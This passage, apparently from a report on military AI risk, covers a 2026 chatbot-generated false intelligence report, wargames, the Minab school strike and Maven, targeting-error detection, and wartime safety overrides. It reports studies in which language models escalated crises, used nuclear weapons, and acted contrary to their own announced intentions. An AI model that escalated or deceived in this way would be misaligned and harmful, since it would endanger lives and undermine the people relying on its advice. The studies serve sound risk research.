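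Enemies have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can pause both sides, and nobody can cancel a strike afterwards. But a missile needs minutes to reach a distant target, drones run out of ammunition, and people usually control the larger weapons. A flash war would more likely begin as a short clash between, say, two groups of armed drones, after which leaders would have to decide how to respond. Cyber operations have fewer physical limits. There is no publicly known case of machines on both sides escalating a battle by themselves, so this part of the argument rests on markets, theory and games.

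### The report about a Chinese ship

There is better evidence for the danger of overconfidence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may make leaders too confident in the information they receive, including from conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside the nuclear chain.

The clearest known example is the false report in spring 2026 that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst's chatbot reached that conclusion by combining public information with secret signals intelligence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains that the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis. US intelligence standards require analysts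 to describe the quality of their sources and their own uncertainty, so readers could reasonably have assumed that somebody had done so.

Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military had planned to intercept the ship. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said that military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped to produce it, and called off the mission. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

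Important details are missing. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that its destination is also unknown. We also don't know what made the officials look again, or whether the chatbot's output included caveats that the analyst left out. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. A Defense Department official told her that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, so the government has neither confirmed nor denied the story.

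One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war." A boarding might have led to one, but not necessarily. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and US forces followed it for weeks. An inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but neither side used force. In November 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, US special forces boarded a ship carrying cargo from China to Iran, seized part of the cargo and let the ship go on. That did not lead to war either. An armed boarding of a Chinese ship during the Iran war would have been riskier than the *Yinhe* inspection, which China had agreed to. The Maritime Executive expected only a significant diplomatic incident.

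The *Yinhe* also shows that intelligence officers can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 2026, AI reduced the work needed to produce a convincing report. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, but without a count, nobody can say whether AI has made them more common.

If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have been right to conclude that the United States had ordered it. American officials could have blamed the chatbot for the false intelligence that prompted the order, but not for the boarding itself. The danger of false intelligence differs from that of a runaway drone because false intelligence leads people to use force deliberately. The officials probably avoided the boarding because a cargo ship covers only about 25 or 30 kilometres in an hour, which gave them time to check the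 report. If the same error had been about an incoming missile, they would have had only minutes to check it.

### What happens in wargames

Because real cases are so few, researchers also study simulated crises. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describe a wargame set in a future East Asia. Human players represented the United States, China, Japan, and North and South Korea. They commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and decided how much freedom to give their machines. Some players signalled resolve by giving their machines more freedom, and the machines' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended.

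This was a single game with hypothetical weapons, so it cannot show how often such escalation would happen. But it does suggest why leaders might hand over control at the worst time. If letting machines act alone makes a threat more believable, both sides have a reason to do it in a crisis.

In early 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues replaced the human players with language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst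 was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which would be a poor choice of adviser. These models are now outdated, and the study had no human players for comparison.

Later in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated the teams. The models' strategies were broadly similar to the experts', but their actions differed significantly and could be more aggressive. A model that matches experts on most choices could still be dangerous if it differs on whether to open fire.

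The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then acted, sometimes contradicting the announcement. The available actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. No model surrendered or made a real concession, although some reduced the level of violence.

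Payne also included accidents in the games, making some actions more severe than the model had chosen. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. They twice took GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, but both times it had already chosen to use or threaten nuclear weapons on a large scale. With only three accident-free games, the study can't show how much the accidents added to the escalation. Time pressure may also raise the risk, because GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive when it knew that a game had a deadline.

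These results don't show how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. Human leaders could lose their families and cities, and they have avoided nuclear use in every crisis since 1945. A language model in a game faces no such losses and may respond as if the crisis were fiction. The results are better evidence of what the models might recommend if a staff officer asked one for options. Even then, the officer could phrase the question differently, ask again or reject the answer, and nobody had that role in Payne's games.

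### A malfunction as an excuse

There is also a good case that machines make crises easier to control, because their owners can blame a malfunction and the other side can accept that explanation without looking weak. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India at first blamed a malfunction.

Governments have also tolerated the loss of uncrewed aircraft fairly well. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iran but called it off, saying he had learned the strike might kill about 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone." In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the United States only protested. A similar collision near China in 2001, between a Chinese fighter and a crewed American spy plane, was harder to settle.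 The fighter pilot died, and the spy plane had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days.

These cases differ in many ways besides the presence of a crew. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, isolated the effect of a crew by having groups of national security professionals play through similar crises with either crewed aircraft or drones. Groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint than groups that lost a crewed aircraft, and a survey experiment had similar results. The players knew that nobody had really died, but that was true for both kinds of aircraft, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

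Even if governments show restraint after each incident, overall violence could still rise. Governments send drones to places where they would not risk a crew, and their opponents may shoot at drones more readily. If the loss of a crewed aircraft led to retaliation 20% of the time and the loss of a drone only 5% of the time, drones would still cause more retaliation in total if they were lost more than four times as often.

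A drone can also start a crisis that later kills people. In February 2018, an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down, and Israeli jets bombed the vehicle that controlled it. Syrian air defences then shot down one of the jets, whose two crew members ejected. Israel responded with a much larger wave of strikes on Syrian and Iranian targets in Syria.

Blaming the software is the weakest excuse when a machine kills people. In a survey experiment published in 2015, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh asked Americans about military missions that went wrong, some of which involved autonomous weapons. People blamed the weapons' designers and programmers, but they still held political and military leaders responsible. This suggests that blaming the software would not satisfy everyone. Walsh asked about their own side's weapons, though, so the result doesn't show how people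 would respond to a foreign machine that killed their soldiers.

A state could also send in a drone to test an opponent's defences and then claim that it had malfunctioned. If several states did this, governments would be less likely to believe a true report of a malfunction.

### Incident agreements and crisis contact

In the most developed proposal, Horowitz and Scharre called in 2021 for an international agreement on how autonomous systems should behave near foreign forces, with a way to discuss incidents. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a Cold War success that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. That agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Under it, naval officers met every year to discuss complaints.

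Sean Lynn-Jones called the 1972 agreement a "quiet success" in a 1985 article and credited it with reducing serious incidents. Relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed it, so the agreement may not be the only cause. It also did not stop every collision. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

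Machines could follow such rules more consistently than captains do, if they recognise the situations the rules cover. A ship's officer can usually tell that another ship is in distress rather than attacking, but an autonomous boat might misread the situation and apply the wrong rule. The two sides would also find it hard to check each other's software, but as in 1972, they could check behaviour by watching how close the other's boats came.

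The United States and China have begun working on a looser arrangement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a dialogue on "superintelligence" planned for November was to create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents and let the two countries share testing methods. A channel for serious AI incidents might not cover a stray drone, so the military memorandum matters too.

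A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Communication worked better in Syria in February 2018, when a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked a base with US troops. American officers contacted the Russian military on a line the two sides had set up to avoid clashes, and the Russians said the attackers were not theirs. US strikes then killed many of the attackers. The line did not prevent the battle, but Russia's denial made it easier for both governments to avoid treating the deaths as the result of a fight between their armies.

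In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons. It could reduce the danger of a flash war if it means that people approve each response before a machine fires, but it would not have helped with the false report on the Chinese ship, because people were already involved throughout.

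States can take some precautions without anyone else's agreement. An armed force can program its machines to respond with no more force than they receive, or to stop after one response until a person decides what to do next. The five-second trading pause in 2010 shows that even a short break can help when programs are reacting to each other. Armed forces might not accept one, though, because a machine that has to wait is an easier target.

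Better labelling of intelligence would have fewer drawbacks. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles already require its AI systems to be traceable, but CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces. If the first page of the report on the Chinese ship had included a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, officials would have had a reason to check the identification before the aircraft took off.

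## How targeting errors go unnoticed in war

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone used force. If a missile hits the wrong building, an army can only find the error afterwards, usually from a distance. It does this through battle damage assessment, the last step of the kill chain. Premise 4, that operators find errors late, depends on how well analysts carry out this assessment.

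### What battle damage assessment looks for

US doctrine divides damage assessment into three stages. Analysts first compare images from before and after the strike to see the physical damage. They then judge whether the target still works, since a radar station can lose a wall and keep running. Finally, they combine satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence to judge how the strike affected a larger system, such as the enemy's air defences.

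All three stages start from the planners' description of the target. If a database lists a school as a barracks and a missile destroys the school, the first stage will record a destroyed barracks. A more accurate missile makes the recorded result look better. A separate process reviews harm to civilians, but it usually starts only if somebody reports the harm.

Attackers also have little evidence of whom they hit. They can rarely visit the site, because the enemy holds it. Aerial images can't show who was inside a building before the strike or who died under the rubble. When a report of civilian deaths arrives, staff compare it with their own strike records and may reject it if those records show no strike at that place and time.

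Analysts also have little to gain from finding mistakes. In 2025, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts completed a third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" them. The finding outraged the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. That dispute was about the extent of the damage, and a finding that a strike had killed the wrong people would be even less welcome.

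### Why a few reports can hide many errors

Suppose an army carries out 600 strikes, 5% of them hit the wrong target, and it notices one error in ten. It makes 30 errors but notices and reports only three. A commander who sees only the reports would estimate the error rate at 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

The expected number of reports is N × e × d, where N is the number of strikes, e is the share that are wrong and d is the chance that somebody notices an error. Three reports in 600 strikes could mean that 5% were wrong and the army noticed a tenth of them, or that 0.5% were wrong and it noticed them all, and nobody could tell which from the reports alone. If the army halved its team of investigators and d fell by half, its strikes would seem to go wrong half as often.

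Checking a random sample solves this problem. If investigators visited 60 of the 600 sites and could recognise every error, they would find three on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 4%. Three errors in 60 visits would give an estimate of 5%, the true rate, although estimates from such a small sample are rough.

Unnoticed errors could also corrupt the targeting software. If developers trained a new version on the 600 strikes and labelled every strike without a report as correct, they would include 27 of the 30 errors as examples to copy.

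A fast campaign leaves less time to learn from a report. Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong because of the same outdated records. If it again notices one error in ten, it will make about 200 strikes on average before it notices one. The report takes a day to reach the planners, who then stop and recheck the rest of the list.

| Pace | Strikes before the planners learn of an error | Wrong strikes by then | Wrong targets they can still remove |
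| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 a day | About 250 | 12 or 13 | 37 or 38 |
| 1,000 a day | All 1,000 | 50 | None |

The faster pace is close to the first day's pace in Iran, and a real report can take much longer than a day. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the war's twelfth day, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That average pace would mean about 3,200 targets in a week. If 5% of them were wrong (an assumption, not an estimate for Iran), a flaw that took a week to find would cause about 160 wrong strikes.

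### Official claims and later counts

| Case | Early official account | Later finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot against Scud missiles, 1991 | 41 interceptions in 42 attempts | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements |
| Serbian tanks in Kosovo, 1999 | About 120 destroyed | 14 wrecks found on the ground |
| Coalition air strikes in Iraq, to 2017 | One in 157 killed civilians | One in five in a ground survey |
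| Drone strike in Kabul, 2021 | Stopped a car bomb | Killed an aid worker and nine other civilians |

President George H. W. Bush announced the Patriot figure during the Gulf War. The Army later lowered its estimate to over 70% in Saudi Arabia and over 40% in Israel. Congress's audit office concluded in 1992 that nobody had the data to determine how well Patriot had performed. Its 9% is therefore the share of engagements with good evidence of success, not a success rate. The system could record that an interceptor had exploded near a Scud, but not whether the Scud's warhead survived. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied news video of the engagements and argued that Patriot had destroyed hardly any warheads.

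After the war, NATO lowered its count of tanks hit in Kosovo to 93. In 2000, *Newsweek* reported that a US Air Force team had searched the sites on foot and found only 14 destroyed tanks. Dummy tanks explain part of the gap, but Serbian troops may also have towed away some real wrecks, so 14 is probably too low. Inspecting a site on the ground gives better evidence than a picture from the air, but some of that evidence can be gone before inspectors arrive.

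The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal made the most careful of these comparisons in *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation of the air war against Islamic State. They surveyed three areas of northern Iraq, identified 103 coalition strikes and interviewed witnesses and survivors. Civilians had died in one in five of those strikes, about 31 times the rate the coalition reported. If those areas were typical, the coalition had acknowledged about 3% of the strikes that killed civilians.

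Not all of those deaths resulted from targeting errors, because a bomb can hit the right target and still kill people next door. But in about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby. One strike destroyed the home of Basim Razzo, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the strike online and described the house as a car-bomb factory.

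On 29 August 2021, drone crews watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the crews believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. Officials took a second explosion as proof that the car had carried a bomb, but investigators later thought it was probably a gas tank.

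The Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days later, after the *New York Times* traced Ahmadi's movements and interviewed his colleagues. Military documents the newspaper obtained in 2023 show that analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes and believed within three hours that at least three children had died. Part of the delay therefore came after the military had noticed the deaths.

In all four cases, the first account was too favourable to the side that fired. But people remember these cases because the first account was wrong, and assessments that turn out to be right are rarely investigated. The cases therefore show how far a first account can be from what happened, but they can't be used to estimate how far off first accounts usually are.

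### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, as Air Force Times reports. It had once been inside the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, a football pitch and playground markings were visible in satellite images. The school also had a website.

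US targeting records still listed the building as part of a naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, explains that the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late.

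Pentagon investigators have examined why nobody caught this in 2026. Their report is unpublished, but Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in the inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's account. An order for an extensive first assault left staff far less time than in earlier wars, so they relied on Maven to speed up the work. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it flagged none for Minab. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site; cuts had left the command with only one.

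CNN's sources describe a different failure. They say the platform used to develop targets did warn that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and needed rechecking, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings were about the age of the records, while staff expected Maven to find errors in them. The remedies differ, because better software might have caught a contradiction that no program had looked for, but it would not have helped commanders who were already ignoring warnings.

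The school learned on the morning of 28 February that war had begun, and teachers started calling parents to collect their children. Many families had half an hour or less to do so. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Teachers had moved some pupils to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile struck there. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, down from an earlier official figure of 168.

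In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission of three independent experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base and concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact".

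AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the mission's finding that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission held that they had not adequately verified this or confirmed that the building was a military target, and had been reckless, which is worse than negligent. Accounts of the Pentagon inquiry focus on old records. Both explanations could be true, because planners who heard that a commander was in the compound could have used a database that still counted the school as part of it. But the mission had limited means of finding out what US planners knew. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the US government did not answer the requests the mission sent in June.

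### What officials knew, and when

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. President Trump nevertheless suggested at first that Iran had done it. Analysts finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week, and these also pointed to the United States. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

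The follow-up was slower. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, but the command kept it. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, which Cohen's sources call unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also say Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputes part of this, saying the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had not published the findings by late September.

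The error at Minab was soon noticed because the dead were children, the strike came on the first day of the war, and outsiders had satellite images and a video of the missile. A strike on a family house with no website would have attracted much less attention. It is unclear how many other entries in the database were equally out of date, or whether anyone rechecked them before the next strikes.

A second strike that day is still in dispute. The UN mission concluded that a US missile had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd, killing 22 people. Central Command said in March that its forces had launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. If the mission is right, either the command's records missed the strike or the command misstated what they showed, and outsiders cannot tell which.

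### The dispute over AI's part

Early reports mostly considered AI an unlikely cause of the strike on a school in Iran. Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that people had probably put the compound on a target list compiled over decades, and that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials on the first inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* report in the Oman Observer.

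Bloomberg's later account lists overreliance on AI among the causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These positions are more compatible than they seem. People classified the building as military years before the war, so AI did not cause the original mistake. The dispute is about why nobody corrected it. If Bloomberg's account is right, AI contributed by helping staff work faster and by leading some of them to trust the software for a check it did not perform. Relying on the software in this way would be automation bias, in the form of an error of omission.

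It was a control failure only in a weak sense. Maven may have done what Palantir designed it to do, but some of its users thought it did more. Nobody has published a record of whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or only displayed it. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, but Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

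Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, blames the military's neglect of targeting as a profession. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps. Either check could well have caught a school with its own website, but wouldn't reliably detect that a family had moved into an empty building last week. Staff could also repeat the same mistake if they treat a target as approved whenever the new feature flags nothing.

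### Drone video in Ukraine

Armies can sometimes check what they hit without waiting for satellite images. In Ukraine, the pilot of a small attack drone usually sees the target until just before impact, and a second drone often films the result. A crew can learn within seconds that it hit a decoy and warn others before the next flight. Units also have a reason to collect evidence, because Ukraine awards them points for hits confirmed on video and lets them exchange the points for new equipment.

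This is a good reply to premise 4 for strikes on vehicles and soldiers near the front, where few civilians remain and a tank is easy to recognise. Video helps less when it is unclear who someone is. The crews in Kabul had eight hours of live video and misread it. The points scheme also rewards crews for proving they hit the enemy, so a crew that has filmed its own mistake gains nothing by submitting the video.

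Autonomous drones may provide the least feedback, because jamming that cuts their radio link also cuts the video. If a drone picks its own target after losing contact, its operators may never see what it chose unless another drone is watching. Fibre-optic drones avoid this problem because their cable carries video until impact, but the cable also lets a person keep control.

### Errors that civilian systems hide

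Civilian organisations can be even slower to find their errors. From 1999, Britain's Post Office used an accounting program called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing when none was. Courts convicted more than 900 local postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. Many had complained from the start, but the Post Office relied on the program's records, much as a military command relies on its own strike log. It took until 2019 for a court to establish that Horizon had serious faults.

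Medical software can fail unnoticed too. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition.

These cases show that errors outside the armed forces can also be discovered late, but outsiders can get at the evidence more easily than in war. Wong's team could compare the program's warnings with patients' records, and the accused in Britain could eventually take the Post Office to court. The family of someone killed in an enemy country has no comparable way to make a foreign army open its files, and investigators may have to wait until the war ends to visit the site. Satellite images and phone videos have narrowed this difference, but they show the damage better than the attacker's reasons for choosing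 the target.

The chance of discovering a targeting error also depends on who was hit. When Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the coalition soon knew of the losses and had strong reason to investigate. If a system mistakenly hits strangers in enemy territory, its operators may count the strike as a success. An army that judges its software by known friendly-fire incidents could therefore badly misjudge the risk to everyone else, even if it is right about the risk to its own troops.

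## Safety limits that are switched off or loosened in wartime

According to premise 5, armed forces loosen safeguards in war, which is also when they use their systems most. The most literal example is battle short, a setting that bypasses protective cut-offs so that equipment keeps running in combat. The name comes from crews who bridged, or "shorted", the fuses of electrical equipment before a fight. On a warship, they might replace the fuses for a gun's motors with copper bars, because a burnt-out motor is less dangerous than a gun that stops turning under fire.

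### What battle short bypasses

A US Navy frigate's gas turbine normally shuts itself down if its oil pressure drops too low, it vibrates too much, or the gas inside gets hotter than 1,530°F (832°C), according to *Local Operating Panel*, a page from a Navy training manual. A button marked "battle override" disables these shutdowns but not two others. The engine still stops if its flame goes out, which would end its power output anyway, or if the power turbine spins too fast, which could break it apart and throw metal across the engine room. The console described in *Masker Air System* has a different set of limits and lets the crew bypass five of nine automatic shutdowns, including the one for a lost flame.

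Ships' computers can have a similar switch. *Battle Short Mode of Operation* explains that the switch keeps an overheating computer running and that some computers sound a horn to warn the crew.

The engine's button has a guard over it, and a sailor normally needs the captain's permission to press it. But a ship's standing orders can list events in which the sailor may press it without asking, according to *Gas Turbine Systems Technician (Electrical/Mechanical) 3, Volume 2*.

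The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007) recommends that any equipment with a battle short have both a visible and an audible warning, and that the switch never bypass protection against catastrophic faults. Contractors don't have to follow these recommendations. The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, requires an official to sign off on any risk that remains in a design, with more serious risks going to more senior officials.

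The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* adds that crews should load or power up weapons as late as possible. Program offices are also supposed to discuss any departure from the guide's safety rules at formal reviews.

### When an override makes sense

Overriding a safeguard makes sense if

p(threat) × cost(threat) > p(failure) × cost(failure).

The left side is the expected loss from leaving the safeguard on, and the right side is the expected loss from switching it off. Suppose a frigate's engine loses oil pressure during a missile attack. If the engine stops, the chance that a missile hits the ship rises by 10 percentage points, and a hit would cost $1 billion. If the engine keeps running, it has an 80% chance of destroying itself, at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost is $100 million if the engine stops and $8 million if it keeps running, so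 the captain should press the button. That would still be right if the expected cost of stopping were a tenth as large, at $10 million.

The decision is harder when the safeguard protects people. Suppose an air-defence crew sees an unknown object approaching and can fire at once or wait for a second check. If it is a missile, waiting will let it through and 20 people will die. If it is a friendly aircraft, firing will kill its crew of two.

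| Chance that it is a missile | Expected deaths if the crew waits | Expected deaths if the crew fires at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.98 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0 |

The crew should fire if the chance is above one in 11, or about 9%. Suppose the true chance is 5%, but a frightened crew thinks it is 20%. By that estimate, waiting would lead to four expected deaths and firing to 1.6, so the crew fires. The crew reasoned correctly from its estimate, but because the estimate was wrong, firing nearly doubled the expected deaths.

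An override can also outlast the threat. Suppose the crew sees two objects during a missile attack, when each has a 50% chance of being hostile, and six more in the quiet hours afterwards, when the chance is 1%. Skipping the second check during the attack saves 18 lives on average. If nobody restores the check afterwards, the crew will kill about 11 more people on average than if it had waited. The override is still better than never skipping the check, but much worse than one that ends on time.

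US warships in the Persian Gulf have both failed to stop a real attack and shot down a civilian aircraft by mistake. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*. The ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down missiles automatically, was on standby, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then made it clearer to captains that they could fire first at an aircraft that seemed hostile. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The new rules were not the only cause, and by then every captain in the Gulf knew what had happened to the *Stark*.

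In February 1991, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when Iraq fired a missile at the battleship USS *Missouri*. The *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar. The Phalanx fired at the cloud and hit the *Missouri* with four rounds, but nobody was hurt. A British destroyer shot down the Iraqi missile. The *Jarrett*'s crew still had good reason to use automatic mode, given what had happened to the *Stark*. US Patriot crews had a similar reason in 2003, when they faced real ballistic missiles.

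### Weapons that must always work and never go off by accident

Designers of nuclear weapons have struggled with this trade-off since the 1940s. To deter anyone, a nuclear weapon must always work when a leader orders its use, but it must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Each lock on the weapon makes an accident less likely but adds a part that could jam.

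Suppose each lock has a 1% chance of jamming after a genuine order and a 1% chance of opening by accident, and the locks fail independently. With one lock, the weapon works 99% of the time and the chance of an accident is one in 100. With three locks, it works 97% of the time and the chance of an accident is one in a million. If a commander in a crisis removed two of the three locks, the weapon would be two percentage points more reliable and 10,000 times as likely to go off by accident.

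Real locks may not fail independently, because one fire could damage them all. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs such safeguards, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding. Since 1968 the United States has required each weapon's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash.

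Officers who worry most that a weapon will fail to launch when ordered may resent the locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes could not delay a launch. If he was right, the locks gave no protection against an unauthorized launch. The Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code.

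Conventional weapons have far less protection of this kind than nuclear weapons. This is partly reasonable, because one accidental shot does much less harm than a nuclear explosion. But armed forces fire conventional weapons much more often, so even a small loss of safety can kill many people over the course of a war.

### Waivers for autonomous weapons

Reviews and approvals are also safeguards, and officials can bypass them too. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2012 version, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two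 under secretaries had to certify that a weapon met 11 requirements, on top of the usual legal and safety rules.

The deputy defence secretary can waive all but the legal part of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole. A waiver is easiest to justify in a war, when testers also have the least time to find faults.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to the outlet, this could mean that no proposed weapon met the criteria or that any that did got a waiver. CSIS suggests that the review was so demanding that nobody tried to go through it.

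The directive's exemptions probably matter too. It doesn't require the review for human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks, such as Patriot and Phalanx. Decision-support systems like Maven don't need the review either, because they aren't weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A program office may therefore be able to avoid the review without a waiver by arguing that its weapon falls outside the definition.

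Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The Pentagon must describe the weapon, give its reasons and say how long it expects the waiver to last. This makes waivers harder to hide, but it doesn't prevent a bad one, and the weapon could be used for weeks before the committees hear about it.

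### Lavender

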